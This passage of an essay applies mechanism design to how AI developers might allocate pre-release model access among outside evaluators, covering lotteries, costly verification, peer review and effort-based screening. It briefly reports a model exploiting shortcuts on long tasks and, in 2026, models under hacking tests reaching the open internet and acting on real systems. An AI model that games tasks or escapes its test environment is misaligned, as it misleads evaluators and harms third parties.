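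### What no rule can combine

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that this choice is unavoidable. With four or more applicants, no rule can be strategyproof and ordinally efficient while also treating applicants with the same ranking equally. *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (Mennle and Seuken, 2016) shows that relaxing strategyproofness a little does not remove the conflict. Ordinal efficiency and equal treatment are incompatible even with the weaker requirement that when an evaluator swaps two neighbouring slots in its ranking, its chance of getting each of the other slots stays the same.

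Requiring a rule to be envy-free creates a similar conflict. The 2014 working paper *Fairness and Efficiency* proves that a strategyproof rule cannot be both envy-free and ex-post efficient.

Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, had already found a conflict between strategyproofness and a more demanding kind of efficiency, which takes account of how strongly applicants prefer one slot to another. Suppose K values three slots at 10, 9 and 0, while L and M each value them at 10, 1 and 0. All three rank the slots alike, so both random serial dictatorship and the serial rule give everyone a 1/3 chance of each slot. K expects 6.33, and L and M expect 3.67 each. If K instead took slot 2 for certain and the others tossed a coin for the other two, K would get 9 and L and M would expect 5 each. Everyone would gain, but a rule that uses only rankings can't identify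 this arrangement, because the three rankings are identical. Zhou proved that with three or more applicants, no strategyproof rule that treats equals equally can always achieve such gains.

| | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is always best | Yes | No |
| Same ranking, same chances | Yes | Yes |
| No evaluator prefers another's chances | No | Yes |
| No mutual gains from swapping slots after the draw | Yes | Yes |
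| Ordinally efficient | No | Yes |
| Efficient in expected value | No | No |

For evaluator access, random serial dictatorship looks better than the serial rule. Applicants can easily understand it, and its loss of ordinal efficiency is likely to be small when there are few slots. Under the serial rule, well-connected evaluators could benefit from knowing what their rivals want, which would restore some of the insider advantage that a lottery is supposed to remove.

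### How bad the worst case is

An assignment can be ordinally efficient and still produce a low total value. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) show in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* that with *n* evaluators and *n* slots, random serial dictatorship's worst-case share of the highest possible total shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. They rescale each evaluator's values so that its favourite slot is worth 1 and its least favourite 0, but the result also holds if each evaluator's values are rescaled to add up to 1.

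No strategyproof rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and neither can any rule based only on rankings, even though the result sounds poor. A slightly simplified version of the paper's bad case for ranking-based rules has 100 evaluators who all rank 100 slots in the same order. Ninety of them are content only with the best slot. Of the other ten, the first is content only with the best slot, the second with either of the top two, and so on up to the tenth, who is content with any of the top ten. A developer that knew these preferences could satisfy ten evaluators, one for each of the top ten slots. A rule that uses only rankings and treats applicants alike must give everyone the same chances, so it satisfies an average of (90 + 1 + 2 + … + 10)/100 = 1.45 evaluators.

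The loss is smaller when there are few evaluators and slots. With three of each, random serial dictatorship always achieves at least two thirds of the best total. The worst case resembles the Zhou-style example above, with one evaluator nearly indifferent between the top two slots and the others caring only about the best one. The constants in the general proof are too loose to give a useful bound for ten applicants.

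The rescaling treats every evaluator's favourite slot as equally valuable, so the bound covers only the loss from giving evaluators the wrong slots. A real allocation could also lose value by giving slots to evaluators that hardly need one, which is why the lottery did so badly against the auction in some of the earlier examples. Without rescaling, however, no strategyproof rule has a useful guarantee.

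The serial rule's worst case for total value is also of order 1/√*n*. It does better on the geometric mean of the evaluators' expected values, which falls sharply if any evaluator gets almost nothing. Garg and colleagues prove that the serial rule achieves at least 1/(ln *n* + 1) of the highest possible geometric mean. For ten evaluators, that is about 30%, so no other assignment could multiply every evaluator's expected value by more than about 3.3.

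### When everyone wants the same slot

Many evaluators would rank slots alike because more time and deeper access are nearly always better. Earlier access is less clearly better, since a team that tests the final safeguards needs a version close to launch. Where the rankings agree, the developer can't use them to decide who gets which slot, and both random serial dictatorship and the serial rule become a plain lottery. Pereyra and Silva (2023) point out that any assignment that fills every slot is then ex-post efficient, so the developer can't use ex-post efficiency to choose among those assignments.

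Evaluators can still differ in how much better they find the deeper slot. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) explains that a developer who doesn't charge can learn evaluators' relative values for the slots but not their absolute values. Suppose a deep slot is worth 10 to one evaluator and 100 to another, and a shallow slot is worth half as much to each. The two will make the same choice between any two lotteries, because multiplying all of an evaluator's values by ten changes none of its preferences. This result extends the earlier proof about identical slots.

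Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a lottery that gets one evaluator to reveal its relative values for three slots. Let the best slot be worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *a*. If the evaluator reports *r* for the middle slot, it gets the best slot with probability (6 − 2*r*³)/8, the middle one with probability (1 + 3*r*²)/8, and otherwise the worst. Its expected value is

(6 − 2*r*³ + *a* + 3*a**r*²)/8,

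which rises until *r* = *a* and then falls, so honesty is best. An evaluator that reports 0 has a 75% chance of the best slot and a 12.5% chance of each of the others. One that reports 1 has a 50% chance of each of the top two and no risk of the worst. With three evaluators, the developer can offer this lottery to whichever comes first in a random order and let the next choose freely. That raises the guaranteed share of the best total from 66.7% to 69.9%. The improvement is small because the first evaluator sometimes misses its favourite slot even though nobody has taken it.

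To learn how much more evaluators value one slot than another, the developer may also have to leave a slot empty. Suppose two evaluators compete for one deep and one shallow slot, and each always gets one of them. An evaluator that values the deep slot at *d* and the shallow one at *s*, and has a chance *x* of getting the deep one, expects a value of *s* + (*d* − *s*)*x*. However much more it values the deep slot, it will say whatever raises *x*. For the developer to get honest answers, evaluators that insist on the deep slot must run some risk of getting nothing.

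The risk can be small. Suppose the deep slot is worth 10 to both evaluators, but the shallow one is worth 9 to K and only 1 to L. Each ticks either "deep" or "flexible", and the developer applies these rules:

- If the answers differ, the evaluator that ticked "deep" gets the deep slot 95% of the time and the flexible one gets the shallow slot. The other 5% of the time, the flexible evaluator gets the deep slot and its rival gets nothing.
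- If both tick "flexible", a coin toss decides who gets which slot.
- If both tick "deep", a coin toss decides who gets the deep slot, and the loser gets the shallow one 90% of the time.

Ticking "deep" raises an evaluator's chance of the deep slot by 45 percentage points and lowers its chance of the shallow slot by 50, whatever the other evaluator does. L gains 4.5 and loses 0.5, so it ticks "deep". K gains 4.5 and loses 4.5, so it has no reason to lie, and a slightly larger risk would give it a reason to be honest. Their combined expected value is 18.55, compared with 15 from a coin toss and 19 from the best possible assignment.

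*Welfare Maximizing Allocation Without Transfers* (Dogan and Uyanik, 2020) shows when it is worth leaving slots unused to match evaluators to slots better. If evaluators' relative values for the slots differ little, an even lottery is optimal, because unused slots would lose more value than better matching would add. If those values differ a lot, the best rule sometimes leaves the less popular slot empty, but never the more popular one. A developer whose slots differ only slightly would therefore do best to assign them by even lottery, without asking evaluators for their preferences.

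*Cardinal Bayesian allocation mechanisms without transfers* (Miralles, 2012) studies the allocation of two objects that are equally attractive on average. Here, these could be a biology slot and a hacking slot of the same length. Under the paper's optimal rule, an applicant trades its chance of one object for a greater chance of the other. Pseudomarkets, in which applicants spend artificial money, extend the idea to more than two objects.

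How strongly applicants prefer some options to others may also hint at how much they value getting any of them. Tokarski cites evidence that poorer households are less selective when they apply for affordable housing. A housing authority could therefore reach needier people by offering a better chance of a home to applicants who accept any location. It is unclear whether the same would work for evaluators, because one that would take any slot might be a versatile team with a lot to offer, or it might mainly want to be able to say that it had tested the model.

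Some evaluators would turn down a shallow slot because the work would not be worth their time. *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (Honarvar, Krysta and Tang, 2026) studies how an organiser can fill as many positions as possible when applicants rank them alike but have private alternatives. For many common distributions of those alternatives, the best rule offers everyone the same lottery and lets them refuse what they draw. If the aim is instead to serve the applicants, the serial rule improves on random serial dictatorship when applicants rank everything alike and differ only in what they would refuse. In that case it is also strategyproof and ordinally efficient (Moulin and Bogomolnaia, 2002, *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*).

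## The case for choosing on merit

A lottery gives evaluators A and J the same chance of access even when A's past reports are clearly better. A developer can read those reports, ask who would do the testing and inspect an applicant's security. If the developer could see everything that mattered, it would reach the first-best total of 27, compared with 16.5 from a lottery, and nobody would have to pay.

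The proof that free reports cannot separate strong applicants from weak ones applies only to information that applicants can hide, so reviewers can still select on merit using the rest. They give each applicant a merit score, a direct but imperfect estimate of the public value its evaluation would produce. A price would instead reflect how much the evaluator wants the slot and can afford to pay. The score's accuracy depends on what reviewers can see and on how applicants behave once they know they are being scored.

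### What developers look for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that the industry body's member AI companies want evaluators with methodological rigour, expertise in the risk under test, independent judgement and security readiness. A rigorous evaluator documents its methods and acknowledges their limits. Expertise should match the risk, so a biologist would assess biological weapons risks and a security specialist would assess hacking risks. Anthropic adds that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

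Security is the easiest of these to check, and the forum expects evaluators to demonstrate it before they get access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work ends. An evaluator can show how it guards against them. METR (2026) reports that outside experts advise it on security and that it conducts tests and audits at least once a year.

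Reviewers can judge an applicant's expertise from past work, but they have to guess whether the applicant's tests will suit a model that no outsider has seen, and nobody can know beforehand whether a test will find a danger.

Merit criteria can also favour wealthy applicants. OpenAI lists stable funding, along with expertise and rigour, among the requirements for effective evaluation. A rich organisation can show stable funding more easily than a university group, and it can better afford an annual security audit. If a developer scored applicants on either, its rule would no longer be wealth-blind, even though it charged nothing for access.

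None of these documents gives weights or a pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell why one evaluator was chosen over another. Anthropic's explanation for choosing Accenture mentions the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which is not on the forum's list. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* offered a more open route, inviting researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models, either by building new evaluations or by demonstrating high-risk abilities under controlled conditions. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

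### Checking a claim instead of charging for it

An applicant knows things its record does not show, such as how many of its tests are ready to run. It can exaggerate them, but the developer can check by interviewing the team or asking it to run the tests on a model that is already public. The risk of being caught and losing the slot discourages exaggeration, much as the risk of overpaying does in an auction.

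Checks take staff time, so a developer would like to make as few as possible. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out the best way to allocate a good when checks are costly and payments are impossible. In their model, one good goes to one of several applicants. Each applicant knows how much the allocator would gain by choosing it. The allocator can learn this exactly by checking, but each check uses resources. All the applicants want the good, and how much they want it doesn't affect the analysis.

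Suppose K, L and M apply for one slot. The public value of each one's evaluation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and a check costs the developer 1.25 in the same units. The best rule makes one evaluator, say K, the favourite:

1. Each evaluator reports the value of its own evaluation.
2. If L and M both report less than 5, K gets the slot and the developer checks nobody.
3. If L or M reports 5 or more, the developer checks whichever of the three made the highest claim.
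4. If the claim is true, that evaluator gets the slot. If it is false, the slot goes to one of the others.

If the true values are 6 for K, 8 for L and 3 for M, the developer checks L and gives it the slot, for a net value of 6.75. If the values are 2, 4 and 3, the developer gives K the slot without checking it, although L would have been better.

L cannot gain by lying. If its true value is 4 and it claims 9, it triggers a check and loses. If its true value is 8, a false claim of 10 also fails the check, and a claim below 8 can only reduce its chance of getting the slot. K's report cannot affect whether step 2 applies, and in step 3 K faces the same check as the others. The mechanism is strategyproof if a fixed rule decides who gets the slot after a false claim (for instance, K gets it unless K made the false claim).

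The threshold of 5 comes from comparing the developer's average result with and without a check. Let *r* be the higher of L's and M's reports. Without a check, the developer gets K's average value, 5. If it checks the highest claim, it gets the larger of *r* and K's value, which averages 5 + *r*²/20, minus 1.25 for the check. The check is worth making when *r*²/20 exceeds 1.25, that is, when *r* exceeds 5.

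| Rule for one slot and three evaluators | Average value after the cost of checks |
|---|---|
| Lottery, no checks | 5.00 |
| Check the highest claim every time | 6.25 |
| Favour K, with a threshold of 5 | 6.41 |
| Developer knows all values for free | 7.50 |

Most of the gain over a lottery comes from checking claims at all. Favouring K adds a little more by avoiding checks that would cost more than they were worth. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule in their model is either a favoured-agent rule of this kind or a random choice among equally good ones. When checks cost more for some applicants than for others, the developer subtracts the cost of each applicant's check from the value they claim, then compares the results.

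An applicant is more likely to be the favourite if its expected value is higher, if its value is less uncertain, or if checking it takes more work. A long-established evaluator fits the first two descriptions, and a government institute with classified methods might fit the third. The rule also needs at most one full check per slot, which is far less work than having a committee read every application closely.

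The model's assumption that a check reveals the truth fits evaluator access least well. A trial on a public AI model would show whether an applicant's tests run, but not what they would find on the new one. If some exaggerated claims pass the check, exaggerating becomes worthwhile again for evaluators that have little chance of access otherwise.

### Checking after the award

A developer short on time could instead award the slot based on the applicant's claims and judge the work later. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that the allocator eventually learns the winner's true value but can take back only a fraction *c* of what the prize was worth to the winner. The penalty is limited because the winner has already enjoyed part of the prize, or because some liars escape punishment.

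Giving the slot to the evaluator with the highest claim fails even with this penalty. A weak evaluator that tells the truth has almost no chance of getting the slot, so it does better to claim the maximum and risk losing part of the slot's value later. Stronger evaluators then have to claim the maximum too, which leaves the developer choosing at random among identical claims.

For honesty to be worthwhile, a weak evaluator must keep a reasonable chance of winning. If *x*(*v*) is the average chance of a slot for an evaluator that reports *v*, then

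*x*(*v*) ≥ (1 − *c*) · *x*(*v*′) for all *v* and *v*′.

With no penalty, *c* is zero and every applicant must have the same chance, as in the earlier proof about reports that carry no penalty. If the penalty destroys 60% of the slot's value, the weakest applicant's chance must be at least 40% of the strongest applicant's.

The best rule depends on the number of applicants. When there are few, the developer gives the slot to the applicant with the highest claim, but sets a floor and a ceiling on claims so that the strongest applicants all tie, as do the weakest. When there are many, applicants report only whether they are above a bar. The developer shortlists everyone who reports being above it, adds some of the others at random, and draws the winner from the shortlist.

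Suppose ten evaluators with values from 10 to 1 compete for one slot, five of them are above the bar, and *c* is 0.6. The five above the bar are all shortlisted, and each of the others joins them with probability 0.4. The winner, drawn at random from the shortlist, has an expected value of about 6.7, compared with 5.5 from a plain lottery and 8 from a draw among the top five. An evaluator below the bar could guarantee itself a place on the shortlist by claiming to be above it, but it would lose 60% of the prize if it won, so it has nothing to gain. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also find that beyond a certain number, extra applicants do not help the allocator.

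A later check on an evaluator could start with its report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state which claim the tests support, what tools and computing budget the model had, and how the testers looked for distorted results. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that the longest task GPT-5.4 could complete would take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and removed those in which the model had exploited a shortcut. If an evaluator had promised such a review and skipped it, anyone with the transcripts could find out. SecureBio publishes corrections when it discovers errors in its reports, which later reviewers can also use.

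A missed danger is much harder to detect. Another evaluator may find it, or users may find it after the release, but a report of "no danger found" can stay wrong for years without anybody noticing.

The penalty could be exclusion from the next release, a lower access tier or the loss of a fee. Events in 2026 suggest that developers would use such penalties sparingly. In July, models that outside evaluators were testing for hacking ability reached the open internet and acted on real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of pre-release models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to sealed test environments and live monitoring, and the tests resumed. OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing and said it would keep working with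 both evaluators involved, the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular.

These lapses involved security rather than inflated applications, and keeping the evaluators may have been the right decision. But the Frontier Model Forum describes qualified experts as scarce, and a developer that needs its evaluators cannot easily ban one. If a weak applicant expects to lose only a tenth of the slot's value for an inflated claim, then to keep it honest the rule must give it at least 90% of the strongest applicant's chance of getting a slot, which is almost a lottery.

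### Letting applicants review each other

The people best able to judge an evaluator's plans often work for other evaluators. Those evaluators are likely to be applying too, so a developer could have the applicants score one another.

D, the fourth-best evaluator in the running example, would then have a good reason to give C a low score. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing studied this incentive in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016). Participants made pictures on a computer and reviewed each other's work. When they competed for a limited reward, they gave more unfair reviews and agreed less with one another, and the average quality of the selected pictures did not improve.

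A selection rule is impartial if an applicant's reviews of others never affect its own chance of selection. Alon, Fischer and colleagues studied such rules in *Sum of Us* (2011), where each applicant endorses any others it likes and the aim is to select those with the most endorsements. If there is one slot, and K and L endorse each other while nobody else has an endorsement, a rule with no random element must choose K or L to avoid selecting an applicant without support. If it chooses K, L can win by withdrawing its endorsement of K, because L is then the only applicant with any support. Alon and colleagues prove that unless there is a slot for every applicant, no impartial rule without a random element can guarantee even a small fixed share of the largest possible number of endorsements.

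The developer can solve this problem by splitting the applicants into two groups at random and using each group's reviews only to choose winners in the other group. D can no longer help itself by marking C down, because they compete for the same places only if they are in the same group, and members of a group don't review each other. Alon and colleagues show that a rule of this type always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible total, on average over the random splits. With more groups, the share approaches 100% as the number of slots grows.

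The guarantee covers the worst case, and a typical loss is much smaller. Suppose the developer splits A to J at random into two groups of five and tosses a coin to decide which group gets two of the three slots. If the reviews are accurate, the winners' expected total is 25.7 out of a possible 27. The total falls short of 27 when the three best evaluators all land in one group, or when the extra slot goes to the group with only one of them.

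Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, found another limit. When each applicant nominates one other, an impartial rule that uses no randomness cannot guarantee both that an applicant whom everyone else nominates will win and that the winner will have at least one nomination. They propose dividing applicants into districts of three or more. An applicant qualifies if a majority of its own district nominates it, and the qualifier with the most nominations from outside its district wins. If nobody qualifies, the prize goes to an applicant named in advance, much like K in the favoured-agent rule.

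Impartiality removes the selfish reason to lie, but it gives nobody a reason to review carefully or to be fair to an organisation they dislike. To encourage careful reviewing, Merrifield and Saari proposed in *Telescope time without tears* (2009) that everyone who applies to use a telescope should rank several rival proposals, and that applicants whose rankings come close to the consensus should get a small bonus. The bonus rewards effort, but it also rewards guessing what others will think.

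The European Southern Observatory tested peer ranking without using the results to allocate telescope time. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues report in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) that 172 applicants volunteered to review eight proposals each. Their rankings matched those of the observatory's usual committee about as well as could be expected, given how much members of such committees disagree.

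The ALMA radio telescope in Chile then used the method for real decisions. In 2021, more than 1,000 reviewers ranked 1,497 proposals, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 2021 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer and colleagues, 2022). About 90% of the assignments matched the reviewer's expertise. Applicants rated 73% of the comments they received as helpful, and found students' comments about as good as senior researchers'. They complained mainly about poor comments and how widely rankings of the same proposal varied. Reviewers tended to favour applicants from their own region, but the analysis found no other significant bias.

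These trials show that applicants can do the work of a committee at a large scale. They are weaker evidence about sabotage among a handful of AI evaluators. An astronomer who unfairly marks down ten proposals out of 1,497 barely improves their own chance, whereas D needs to overtake only C. A developer with ten applicants would therefore need to split them into groups, which a large observatory can do without. It would also have to get evaluators to show unpublished tests to their competitors for the same work. In a field with only two biosecurity groups, each group's chance would depend on the other's review.

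### How much two committees disagree

Honest experts also disagree, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured how often. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so they would have disagreed on about 35% if both had chosen at random.

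The 2021 conference repeated the experiment on 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Their analysis suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the outcome even more arbitrary. This matters for access slots because developers give them to only a few organisations.

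Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference's programme, followed up its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attribute half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Higher scores predicted more citations over the next seven years among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers could identify poor papers but not the best ones.

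Evidence from medical research is more favorable to reviewers. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded proposals, those with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents. The relationship remained after they controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals themselves.

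Nobody appears to have had two committees judge the same pool of AI evaluators. Reviewers might agree more about organisations with long records than about single papers. But citations give researchers a rough measure of whether a committee chose papers well, and there is no equivalent for an evaluation that found nothing.

### A quality bar followed by a lottery

If reviewers can recognise weak applicants but cannot rank strong ones, a developer could use them only to screen out the weak applicants, then draw lots among the rest.

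Suppose reviewers can reliably distinguish applicants A–E from F–J but know nothing about the order within each group. A lottery among the top five gives an expected total of 24, against 16.5 from a lottery among all ten. Choosing the three highest scores would also give an expected 24, because the scores within the top group are noise. The lottery therefore doesn't lower the expected total, and it saves reviewers from arguing over small differences and applicants from lobbying over them. If the scores do carry information within the top group, as Li and Agha's results suggest they might, the lottery lowers the expected total by at most 3.

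Some research funders already use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots for its Explorer Grants among proposals that meet its criteria. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied (39% of those invited), 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not, but only 40% supported it for other types of grant. Support was higher among winners. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

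The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more narrowly. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2022), Heyard, Ott and colleagues estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. Proposals clearly above the funding line get money, those clearly below it do not, and those whose range crosses the line can go into a draw. A developer could do the same by guaranteeing A a slot if every reviewer placed it first, then filling the remaining slots by a draw among the applicants that reviewers could not separate.

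The bar is still a matter of judgement, and an applicant just below it has no chance of being selected. Lowering the bar reduces this problem but lets more weak evaluators into the draw. In the example, lowering it to admit A to H reduces the expected total from 24 to 19.5.

### Gaming the score and building a record

Once applicants know what reviewers reward, they can supply more of it. An evaluator scored on the number of reports it publishes may write several short ones instead of a thorough one. If reviewers count the problems it finds, it may look for easy ones. Checking the work would catch some of this, but only if the checker looked at more than the counts used in the score.

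Developers also influence the record that reviewers would rely on. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications for accuracy and confidentiality, and its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator may therefore be unable to show its most important finding to the next developer.

Past access also helps evaluators get more access. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access after a year in which METR had reviewed several of its risk reports. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November 2026, and between those dates it published a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Reuters, SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report and may get more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

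Promoting evaluators on their record is a sensible way to learn whom to trust. The prospect of promotion can also give them a reason to do good work when the threat of a ban would not be credible. But an equally able group that misses the first step will have no record to show at the second.

This effect can be large in research funding. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost identical scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much funding, a gap of about €180,000. The study found no evidence that work made possible by the first grant explained the gap, which arose partly because the losers applied less often afterwards.

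The favoured-agent rule makes this worse if a developer uses it at every release. Favouring a familiar evaluator saves checks now, but the model covers only one round, so it leaves out the value of learning how good the others are. A developer could counter this by accepting trials on public models as evidence of skill, so newcomers could build a record without a slot. It could also reserve a slot for newcomers above the bar. If A and B were the incumbents and a lottery gave the third slot to C, D or E, the expected total would be 26 instead of 27, and one more evaluator could show its skill at each release.

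## The case for non-cash costs: effort, waiting and forgone access

Reviewers can check an applicant's record, but they can't see how much the applicant wants a slot. A price would reveal this, and so can other sacrifices. If a developer demands a 60-page application, an evaluator that barely wants the slot won't write one. Even if nobody reads the pages, writing them shows the slot is worth at least that much work to the applicant.

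Economists call such a task an ordeal, and the use of wasted effort in place of payment "money burning". The earlier proof about free reports no longer applies, because making a claim now takes effort. But that effort also reduces the total, because nobody receives the time spent on a pointless form, whereas the developer receives the winners' payments in an auction.

Suppose K and L compete for one slot by doing more and more work until one gives up. The slot is worth 10 to K and 4 to L. L gives up after 4 units of work, so K wins with a net gain of 6. A lottery would yield an average gain of 7. If the slot were worth only 2 to L, the contest would yield 8 and the lottery 6. As Hartline and Roughgarden point out, the contest is better only if the winner values the slot more than three times as much as the loser.

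### When a contest wastes more than it gains

In the earlier example of three slots and ten values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the auction's winners paid 1.91 for slots worth 2.45 to them. If they had wasted effort worth 1.91 instead, the net total would be only 6/11, or about 0.55, against 1.5 for a lottery. The contest gets worse with more applicants. With 100, the top four values are so close together that the winners' net total falls to about 0.06, while the lottery still yields 1.5.

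Hartline and Roughgarden's general rule uses two facts about the distribution of values. *F*(*v*) is the share of evaluators with values below *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the density at *v*, which measures how common values near *v* are. Under a truthful rule, raising the chance of a slot for evaluators near *v* also benefits everyone with a higher value, because they no longer have to do as much work to set themselves apart. The share that benefits is 1 − *F*(*v*), while the extra slots go to evaluators with density *f*(*v*). Each slot that goes to an evaluator with value *v* therefore adds, on average,

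(1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*)

to the net total. In the example, this equals 1 − *v*, so giving a slot to an evaluator with a value of 0.9 adds only 0.1. The three contest winners have average values of 10/11, 9/11 and 8/11, so they add 1/11, 2/11 and 3/11, which gives the 6/11 above.

The inverse of this fraction, *f*(*v*) / (1 − *F*(*v*)), is the hazard rate. If it rises with *v*, as it does for evenly spread or bell-shaped values, slots add less when they go to evaluators with higher values. The developer would then like to favour low values, but no truthful rule can give an evaluator a worse chance for having a higher value. The best rule is therefore a lottery, which gives everyone the same chance. If the hazard rate falls, as it does when a few evaluators value the slot far more than the rest, the contest is optimal. With an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant and the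 two rules are equally good. If the rate rises over some values and falls over others, the best rule separates some groups of evaluators by effort and draws lots within them.

Chakravarty and Kaplan (2013), in *Optimal allocation without transfer payments*, also find conditions under which a lottery is best and others under which the goods should go to whoever spends the most effort or time to get them. They find that the best rule does not depend on how scarce the goods are. Condorelli (2012), in *What money canʼt buy*, finds the same for his ranking of applicants, which also covers applicants who differ in visible ways and goods that differ in quality. A developer therefore has no reason to replace a lottery with long forms just because more evaluators apply. In an earlier version, *What money can't buy*, Condorelli (2009) finds that a priority list based on expected values is best when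 the distributions of applicants' values have increasing hazard rates. In that case, a developer that expects A to value a slot more than J should put A first without making either of them work for it.

These results include only the value of a slot to evaluators. If the public value of each evaluation were *m* times its private value, the contest in the example would yield 2.45*m* − 1.91 and the lottery 1.5*m*, so the contest would yield more once *m* exceeded about 2. Wasted effort matters less when evaluations have a high public value, provided that the evaluators that want slots most also do the most useful work.

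### A fixed task for rare high values

Suppose ten evaluators apply for one slot, and each values it at 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise at 1. The developer asks each whether its value is high. If any say yes, the developer picks one of them at random, and the winner must complete a task that takes effort worth about 0.94. If none do, it picks one of the ten at random and sets no task.

The task has to be just burdensome enough to deter low-value evaluators from claiming a high value. A low-value evaluator that reports truthfully wins only if the other nine also have low values and it wins the draw, a chance of 0.9⁹/10, or 3.9%. Claiming a high value raises its chance to 65.1%. The task must therefore use up at least 0.94 of the slot's value of 1, leaving the evaluator with no more than 0.039/0.651, or 0.06. At least one evaluator has a high value 65.1% of the time, so the expected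 net total is 0.651 × (100 − 0.94) + 0.349 × 1, or about 65, compared with 10.9 from a lottery.

The developer can also make this rule strategyproof, without changing the expected total, by setting a task with a burden of 0.9 if nobody else claims a high value and 1 if somebody does.

| Expected value after wasted costs | Three slots, values spread evenly over 0 to 1 | One slot, values of 100 or 1 |
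|---|---|---|
| Auction for money | 2.45 | 65.5 |
| Lottery | 1.50 | 10.9 |
| Open contest of effort | 0.55 | 38.4 |
| Fixed task | No more than 1.50 | 64.9 |

The open contest does worse than the fixed task because two evaluators that both value the slot at 100 will compete until almost nothing is left of that value. A developer that uses an ordeal should therefore limit it, for example by capping the length of applications. If the developer can already see which evaluators value the slot highly, it doesn't need the task.

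A long application also takes up the time of evaluators who lose. Hartline and Roughgarden note that a rule requiring work from everyone, including the losers, can achieve the same expected total. In the example, each evaluator claiming a high value would do 0.61 units of work before the draw, instead of doing 0.94 units only if it won.

They also measure how much a developer can lose by replacing money with waste. With *n* evaluators and *k* slots, the best money-burning rule guarantees a share of the first-best total proportional to 1/(1 + log(*n*/*k*)), and no such rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a rule that randomly picks a difficulty at which *k*, 2*k*, 4*k* or more applicants stay interested, then draws lots among them. With 1,024 applicants for two slots, this rule guarantees a twentieth of the first-best total, whereas a lottery guarantees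 only 1/512. With 16 applicants for two slots, both guarantee an eighth. The result is therefore much less useful for a field as small as frontier evaluation.

A developer that knows nothing about the distribution of values could mix the two approaches. For one slot and two applicants, Hartline and Roughgarden's *Optimal Platform Design* describes a random mixture of a lottery and weighted auctions that always achieves at least three quarters of the most that any symmetric rule designed for a known distribution would achieve with the same two values. No other rule guarantees a larger fraction.

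### Effort that is useful in itself

Security certification is partly an ordeal, but it also makes theft of the model less likely. In *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, Tokarski (2025) represents the useful share of a cost by a number γ between 0 and 1, mainly for fees, but the same number can describe effort. In the example with evenly spread values, the open contest then yields (6 + 21γ)/11. Even that contest would do better than the lottery, which yields 1.5, if more than half of the effort improved security.

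A contest is unlikely to stay that useful for long. Once an evaluator can protect the model well enough, further audits add little, and repeating the same paperwork for each developer adds almost nothing. A developer could get most of the benefit by requiring a fixed standard and accepting certificates that evaluators obtained for other developers. Evaluators that meet the standard would then compete in some other way or enter a lottery.

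Application essays are becoming less useful because AI makes them easy to polish. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer that sees applicants' work histories and also asks for reports, which some applicants can inflate with much less effort than others. They assume that this ability is unrelated to how well someone would do the job. As the differences in ability grow, the best rule, taking applicants' effort into account, gets closer to ignoring the reports and choosing on work history alone.

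Qian and Yu propose admitting applicants with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding report. As the differences grow, the report route fills a smaller share of places but still captures almost all the gain that reports can offer. For access slots, this would let A skip the essay and give a newcomer a way in. The assumption fits AI evaluators less well than it fits the surgeons in Qian and Yu's example, because getting good work out of AI systems is part of an evaluator's job.

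An employer that cares only about whom it hires may keep demanding reports from applicants that no longer help. Qian and Yu show that the burden on applicants can then approach the full value of the job to them. A developer has a similar incentive to ask for too much, since evaluators write the applications in their own time.

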